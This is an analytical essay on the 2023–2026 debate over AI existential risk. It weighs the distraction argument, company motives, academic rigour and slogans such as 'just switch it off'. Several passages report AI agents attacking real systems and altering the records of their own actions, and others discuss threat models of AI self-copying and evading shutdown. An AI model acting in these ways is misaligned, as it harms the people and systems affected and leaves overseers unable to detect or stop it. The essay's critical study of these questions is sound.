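Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The table gives the effects and the main reply to each.

| Alleged effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this more simply |
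| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives in many industries have long had this influence, and usually play risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present problems, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically false pictures |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

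The reply about investment is convincing, since a product that people wanted to use is a much better reason to invest than a warning. The reply about companies is weak, because Google's reaction to an embarrassing failure shows that it protects its brand, but not which risks its executives stress to legislators. A better example is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged in 2024 that the company's employment agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to stop them.

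The reply about politicians works for the United States but less well for Britain, whose AI summit in November 2023 was largely about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this focus natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. The comparison is reasonable for a single event, but it would not excuse a government that then neglected local problems.

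Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since someone who starts to worry about AI for one reason may notice others. But they concede that there can be some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator concerned mainly with discrimination may make developers remove biased text from their training data, which might do nothing about existential risk. The disagreement is then about how much distraction there is, and showing that present harms still get some attention can't settle that.

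### Attention and money after 2023

To measure whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms, one has to estimate how much coverage those harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about harm from AI, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, they publish 300, of which 240 are about present harms. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, although its share has fallen to 80%. But if ChatGPT alone would have led to 300 articles about present harms, the warnings displaced 60 of them.

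Swoboda and colleagues rely on a rough 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald of whether attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and for the people and groups that campaign on them, adjusting for general interest in AI. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright, but more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Several critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of warnings in spring 2023.

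The funding data are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

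President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in autumn 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. This suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out all other concerns.

This evidence counts against a large, immediate distraction, but it is much weaker evidence about a small or slow one. The data end in 2023, and foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these grant decisions probably began before the warnings. The search analysis also assumes that no other events affected both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admits is false. The low share of news stories that mentioned extinction up to October 2024 fits his conclusion, but the far larger wave of warnings in 2026 needs a separate study.

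### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how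 significant they would be.

In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

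One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third, larger experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. The drop was probably a fluke, but the paper's title still claims slightly more than its data support. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says the debate about long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...".

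Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of present harms. Most people probably consider a threat to humanity's survival more serious than biased software, so the question may have measured something vaguer than the size of the harm.

A bigger limitation is that participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines within a single survey, so they can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or how editors, funders and politicians choose between subjects when readers are equally willing to hear about either.

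Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of predictions about extinction, responded to the study by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear of distraction had also proved unfounded among the coalitions that influence policy, because campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. This is one observer's judgement, but it concerns the politics, which the experiments leave out.

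### Which warnings make people act

A test that makes people choose between messages better reflects how those messages compete for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

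Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can greatly lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. The method also measures only relative appeal, so the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come last. The test took place before the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026, which may have made the danger seem less abstract.

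Still, the result counts against the view that talk of extinction easily drives other subjects out of people's minds. Such talk would be a poor way for a company to make voters forget about their jobs. However, a theme that moves few voters could still fascinate ministers or journalists.

Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about existential risk. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because public pressure on those subjects could lead to rules that also reduce the larger danger. This reverses the distraction argument, since attention to present harms could help reduce existential risk. Some measures serve both purposes, and Brauner and Chan (2023) mention audits as an example in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. But such a campaign might win nothing more than a ban on chatbots for children, which would help children without making a takeover less likely.

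### Why companies might want to sound dangerous

Critics suggest several ways an AI company could benefit from warning about extinction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Fear of future systems could delay rules about present ones. If governments respond with expensive safety requirements, the largest companies can afford them more easily than smaller rivals. An audit that costs $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

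Kayser-Bril compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by demanding more research. He argues that AI companies have found a new way to avoid regulation by talking about a future harm so large that present ones seem minor. As evidence, he cites the executives, including Musk, who called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe one themselves.

The theory would make AI companies unusual, because companies normally hide a danger for fear that customers, investors and governments may react badly to it. Tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, and Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening the public about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to want more of it.

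*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposes a way to test whether the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were sincere. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. They did not, so they presumably didn't believe it. But the statement gave no date, so a signatory could consistently sell AI systems in 2023 while fearing those that might exist in 2035.

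The test became harder to pass in 2026, when senior staff spoke of extinction within a decade. Executives usually answer that if they stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. That may be true, but any company in a race can use the same excuse. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay are better evidence of sincerity, because the companies gave something up.

Many people who issue warnings have no such motive. Hinton left Google partly to criticise the industry freely, and many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics. Executives also disagree with one another. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that problems other than existential risk deserved full attention. Meta stood to gain from that position too, since rules against catastrophic risk fall mainly on companies that build the most capable models. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's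 warnings because of his job has the same reason to distrust Clegg's reassurance.

### What the warnings cost in 2026

Lennard suggests that the warnings of September 2026 may have been hype to attract investment, but she notes that AI shares fell in the days after them. According to the Associated Press, subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month. In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News.

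The warnings caused only some of these setbacks. The commission had begun its investigation in the summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit over the slowdown is more clearly a result of the warnings, because it would have made no sense if the executives had kept quiet.

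The warnings did the companies considerable harm, which makes it less likely that they were a marketing campaign but doesn't rule it out. The executives may have misjudged the reaction, or may have expected Congress to reject a ban and accept something milder that suited them. The White House accord they signed in September left most of the checking to the companies. An executive may also sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still prefer the safety rules that hurt his own company least.

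### Trusting the speaker and checking the claim

Suppose that a leaked memo proved the warnings were a sales tactic. We would have good reason to ignore the executives' word, but we would know no more than before about whether advanced AI is likely to seek power. The effect of a motive on testimony can be worked out with Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

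Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. You also think a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. A warning then multiplies the odds by 3 and raises your probability to 25%. If you learn that the company profits from such warnings and would issue one 80% of the time even without a danger, the multiplier falls to 1.125, and the warning raises your probability from 10% to only about 11%.

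The motive makes the warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the probability below the original 10%. That would take evidence against the danger itself.

A motive matters more when readers have to take more on trust. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's premises without caring who pays him. The records of the Hugging Face attack are harder to check, but outside investigators read many of them. When Anthropic withholds the evidence that METR found most informative about faster AI research, readers depend on other people's honesty, and it is reasonable to ask what those people stand to gain. Jecker and colleagues are right that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they offer ethical guidance about AI. The usual remedy is disclosure and independent checking, rather than assuming that the opposite of what the companies say is true.

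The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses Nature's editors of confusing these matters. They called warnings about extinction "fearmongering narratives" and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand, without assembling comparable expertise to show that the warnings were wrong. Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers who wanted to launch overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. He argues that a good safety procedure ignores attacks on the character of the people who give a warning, unless those attacks affect the warning's credibility.

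His title stands for the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests, as a very crude limit, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop discussing extinction altogether, but it is less helpful for deciding how to divide a budget. A risk can be too large to ignore and still deserve less of the next million dollars than a problem that money can solve more easily.

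### TESCREAL and the argument from origins

Another criticism concerns where the ideas came from. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, which traces the drive to build AGI to a group of ideologies and connects them with the eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. For instance, transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people far beyond their present limits, and longtermists consider improving the distant future a key moral priority.

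In *The Media Is Failing Us*, published on November 2, Torres (2026) urges journalists to learn this history before they interview people such as Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Coxon and Soares. Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, writes that its members hope for a civilisation of trillions of digital beings spread across the universe, that they founded the leading AI companies to bring it about, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. On this account, an "existential risk" is anything that would prevent that civilisation, so a journalist who repeats the term may be unknowingly adopting the movement's goal.

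Part of this is useful, since Bostrom's definition does depend on a view of humanity's potential. Shared origins also matter, because ten warnings from researchers who learned the same arguments from the same few writers are weaker evidence than ten reached independently. This is relevant to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where many of the AI experts had links to effective altruism.

But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for divine harmony when he found a law of planetary motion, and astronomers still use it. The question of whether an AI system will resist being switched off has the same answer for a transhumanist and a trade unionist. The danger would also threaten everyone now alive, so it doesn't matter only to people who dream of colonising space.

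The label also covers people who want very different things. Soares wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Altman runs a company that is trying to build it. If TESCREAL describes both, it can't explain why they disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, notes that people associated with these ideologies don't all hold every view described, and that many who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. Torres's claim that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement is too strong, because Meta was a social media company long before it began working on superintelligence.

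Torres writes that a superintelligence "aligned" with the movement's values would probably lead to the extinction of our species, because digital or enhanced successors would replace us. Yudkowsky, by contrast, fears extinction because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. A reader who accepts Torres's whole account has a reason to distrust the companies and some of their critics, but also another reason to think that AI poses an existential risk.

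## Whether scholarly debate is more rigorous than public debate

Torres wants journalists to learn more about existential risk before they report on it. Others would prefer to move the question out of the media and into careful academic argument. That would help only if academic argument is more careful than public debate, and two recent papers find serious gaps in it.

### Are sceptics missing from the journals?

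Swoboda and colleagues argue that people who think AI could end humanity have made their case both to the public and in academic work, while critics get plenty of space in newspapers and interviews but hardly any scholarly publications develop their position rigorously. They name one exception, Müller and Cannon's paper on the two meanings of "intelligence". If Swoboda and colleagues are right, the critics' arguments reach a large audience before anyone has checked them for hidden premises or invalid steps.

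There were more exceptions than that by the time Swoboda and colleagues published their paper in November 2025. Thorstad had argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a philosophy journal, Gallow had questioned how much instrumental convergence supports predictions of catastrophe, and Jecker and colleagues had defended a version of the distraction argument in a journal of medical ethics. Price had examined and rejected Nature's version of that argument. Swoboda and colleagues cite a blog post by Thorstad but not his journal article.

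A narrower version of their thesis is more convincing. Most sceptical philosophers test technical premises about intelligence and goals. Opinion writers more often say that talk of extinction is a distraction, that human folly is the real danger, or that people will have time to intervene. Scholars had paid much less attention to those three arguments, so writing them out as numbered premises was useful.

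Swoboda and colleagues assemble each argument from several people's remarks and say that they do not attribute it to any of them. The drawback is that no critic is committed to the version they refute, so a critic could reasonably reply that its weakest premise was never part of the case. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The paper discloses this affiliation, which doesn't make any premise false. But its main evidence that AI companies won't cooperate is that they ignored the institute's own call for a pause, so a check of that step by someone less involved would be useful.

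Journals sometimes provide such checks. In a published reply to critics of their survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues consider a comparison between AI and rival states. They answer that states deter one another because each can seriously damage the other, whereas people may be unable to deter AI systems that are vastly more powerful. They also accept that over thousands of years states could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The exchange doesn't settle the dispute, but it narrows it to a more specific question about the balance of power between people and AI.

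### Eighty-one peer-reviewed papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They expected papers in Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that universities use to judge research, to meet high standards of argument. On 27 September 2024 they searched both for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". The search returned 233 results, including 45 duplicates. The reviewers kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

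They found three main faults. First, many papers describe AI in human terms, as a rival that will defeat people. A "considerable proportion" connect the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without evidence that machines could have these. Second, the papers use many probabilities and thresholds that have little support, which makes guesses look objective. Third, almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, ownership and regulation. The few exceptions include Thorstad, who points to physical limits on computing, and a paper by Leggett that compares uncontrollable AI with a market economy in which companies already manipulate people for profit.

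The third fault is the most serious, because the speed of AI progress and people's chances of stopping a dangerous system both depend on chips and institutions. The first does less damage to the case as a whole, since Carlsmith's argument, for example, does not require AI to be conscious. As for the second, numbers can reassure as well as alarm. A paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, one of the review's own examples, suggests, according to the review, that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk to about 0.05%.

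The review has its own weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues write "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no" instead of giving counts, so readers can't tell whether 20 or 60 of the papers have a given fault. Their search took place almost two years before the hacking incidents of 2026. A later search would still have missed most of the best evidence about the incidents, because METR, AISI and the companies published it outside journals. Bareis and colleagues admit that critical scholars seem to publish outside the two databases they searched, which partly supports Swoboda's thesis.

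The review goes too far in concluding that scenarios of AI escaping control are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Bad arguments in 81 papers are a reason to distrust the papers, but their conclusion could still be true for better reasons. The review also passed peer review with some odd mistakes. It calls the program that beat the best human Go players "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company. It also says that the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" attacks the idea.

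Peer review evidently doesn't guarantee rigour on this subject. One likely reason is that editors choose referees from the paper's own field, and referees who share an assumption with the author may not notice that it needs defending.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

People may also disagree because they have never had to answer each other properly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, after its tournament had left superforecasters and AI experts far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried group were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight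 weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The peer-reviewed account is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Risk Analysis, 2025).

The table gives the median answer in each group.

| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
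| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but even this overstates how far the two sides persuaded each other. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

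Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. An example from the report shows how this works. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some discovery has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average is still

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1.0%

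because a consistent forecaster can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The Hugging Face attack came close to this but does not clearly answer the question, partly because some of those agents knowingly ended their own runs.

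Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed over how long AI would take to far surpass people in all relevant fields, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected more general beliefs. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

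The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how ordinary researchers would react to such a debate. It also defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so permanent disempowerment counted only if it caused one of these. The debate clarified the disagreement more than it reduced it. Still, unlike most television debates, it showed that both sides expected very capable AI this century and that some sceptics considered even a 1% risk high.

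### "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade"

The same care can improve the slogans people hear in the news. Coxon wrote, in a thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Read literally, this is a claim about their beliefs, and Coxon was a good witness because he had worked with them for three years. It doesn't establish whether those beliefs are true. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that the media too rarely distinguish what Coxon is in a position to know from speculation.

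The sentence is too vague to assess. Coxon and Hubinger both said they feared superintelligence, so "AI" can't mean today's models. "Kill us all" also needs a definition. Soares insists on "the last human drawing the last breath", while Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). If most people died, up to four billion could still survive. "Could" is vague too, because it is compatible with any probability above zero.

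A version that people can argue about is: *there is at least a 1% chance that by 31 December 2030 a superintelligence, acting against its developers' intentions, will have killed every human being.* The 1% is an arbitrary choice, but some figure is necessary. The claim depends on four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. AI companies build a superintelligence by the end of 2029, probably by having AI do most of the research.
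2. It has goals that conflict with human survival.
3. People fail to contain it or shut it down.
4. It kills everyone, including people in isolated communities, before 2031.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Models did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method | Progress slows down again during 2027 |
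| 2 | Agents attacked real systems, and Hubinger says there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The attacks look like recklessness rather than lasting goals | Stronger models behave well even when they can't tell that they are being tested |
| 3 | Companies are racing, and their promises to slow down are not binding | OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic delayed its next model | Governments pass and enforce limits |
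| 4 | RAND could not rule out an engineered pathogen | Some communities would cut themselves off | Defences stop simulated attacks in realistic exercises |

The four probabilities must average about 32% for their product to reach 1%, since 0.32⁴ is roughly 0.01, and 56% for it to reach 10%. Hubinger isn't committed to that, because his estimate covers a full decade.

Sceptics dispute different premises. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport rejects the first, asserting that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that some scenarios confuse intelligence with power. An AI trying to cover the planet with factories would run into planning rules, courts and protesters. This objection is relevant to the third and fourth premises,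 but such obstacles would not stop a system that acted in secret.

The fourth premise looks weakest because it allows so little time. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that assembling a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and order, and fails if one piece is out of place. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Soares replies that such details are beside the point, because a superintelligence could find methods nobody has imagined. His reply has some merit, since one can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a novice without predicting the moves. But a grandmaster with only a king can't checkmate anyone, so we also need to know what resources the AI would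 have.

Khlaaf also objects more generally that scientific claims must be falsifiable. The 2031 date doesn't help much, because a 1% estimate could still have been right if everyone is alive then, and nobody will be there to confirm it if everyone is dead. People can test the claim only through its earlier premises, so the last column of the table matters most.

The claim also leaves out how the risk depends on what people decide to do. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports Amodei's objection that a single percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He says the chance is very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one. Suppose the risk is 1% if developers slow down and 19% if they race, and both choices are equally likely. The overall risk is then 10%, but neither choice carries that risk, so a better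 claim would give both the 1% and the 19%.

### "Just switch it off"

In WVIA's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), an NPR interview, Coxon himself raised the usual objection that people could turn a dangerous AI off. He answered by imagining a system far more intelligent than people that could hack any device on the planet. That answer needs more support, because it assumes abilities that many sceptics doubt. But the objection is as vague as Coxon's own slogan, since it leaves out which system people would turn off, who would do it and by when.

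With the same deadline, the claim becomes: *until the end of 2030, if any AI system becomes dangerous, people will be able to stop every copy of it before it does irreversible harm, and they will do so.* This also has four premises:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. They can find every running copy.
3. Whoever controls the machines is willing to accept the cost of a shutdown.
4. The system can't prevent it.

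The fourth premise is well supported for today's systems. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The premise would be weaker if there were clear evidence that a model had copied itself to outside machines and kept running after its developer tried to stop it.

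The first premise is less secure because agents may try to alter the records of their own actions, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and people can't respond to a danger that is missing from the records. Developers could test how far they can rely on noticing an AI's misconduct by regularly having one team conceal it and another try to detect it.

The second premise is already false for some models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no company or government can switch them all off. Even if the weights are secret, finding every copy becomes harder as the number of copies grows. If there were 100 copies and investigators had an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding them all. The third premise becomes less likely as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI. Checking whether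 they can operate without AI for a day would test that premise.

"Just switch it off" is therefore good advice only until a model spreads beyond its developer's data centre. Soares told Scripps News that once robots can build power plants and more robots, people "silently cross the point of no return", and that they have to stop before then, so he accepts that switching off works for a time. The two slogans conflict mainly over how long that period will last and whether people will use it. METR's tests for self-copying and resistance to shutdown bear directly on this disagreement, and were among the few cruxes that mattered to both sides in the forecasting debate.

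### The case for the press

None of this is a good reason to leave the subject to scholars. Bareis and colleagues' review came out 16 months after their search, while Scribner's explanation appeared the day after Coxon resigned. Scribner writes that "doom" means different things to different people and that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and quotes Hinton calling anyone's estimate, including his own 10% to 20%, a wild guess. But a chart near the top shows that experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, which readers of an article about AI killing everyone could easily mistake for the chance of extinction.

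The Scripps News story, which came from CNN, does much of what a good referee would do. It puts each proposed cause of extinction to people who know about microbiology, nuclear security and engineering. It also includes Soares's reply, which shows that he and Xing disagree about whether anyone needs to describe a mechanism at all.

Reporters also uncover incidents that companies have not disclosed. Scribner links to a Reuters investigation of one such case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Companies disclosed other incidents themselves, but they can choose what to disclose and which outsiders get access. A scholar who relied only on official reports would not have known about the German case.

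The press also opened the question to people who have no part in academic debate but would bear the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how an obscure argument about P(doom) became a concern for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people, who asked why companies were racing to build something that their own staff feared. Their question is reasonable, and specialists can't answer it alone, since it is partly about how much risk a few companies should be allowed to impose on everyone else. Publicity may also affect the risk. The three forecasters who lowered their estimates because the public and policymakers had started to pay attention evidently thought so, although they could have been too hopeful about the effects of that attention.
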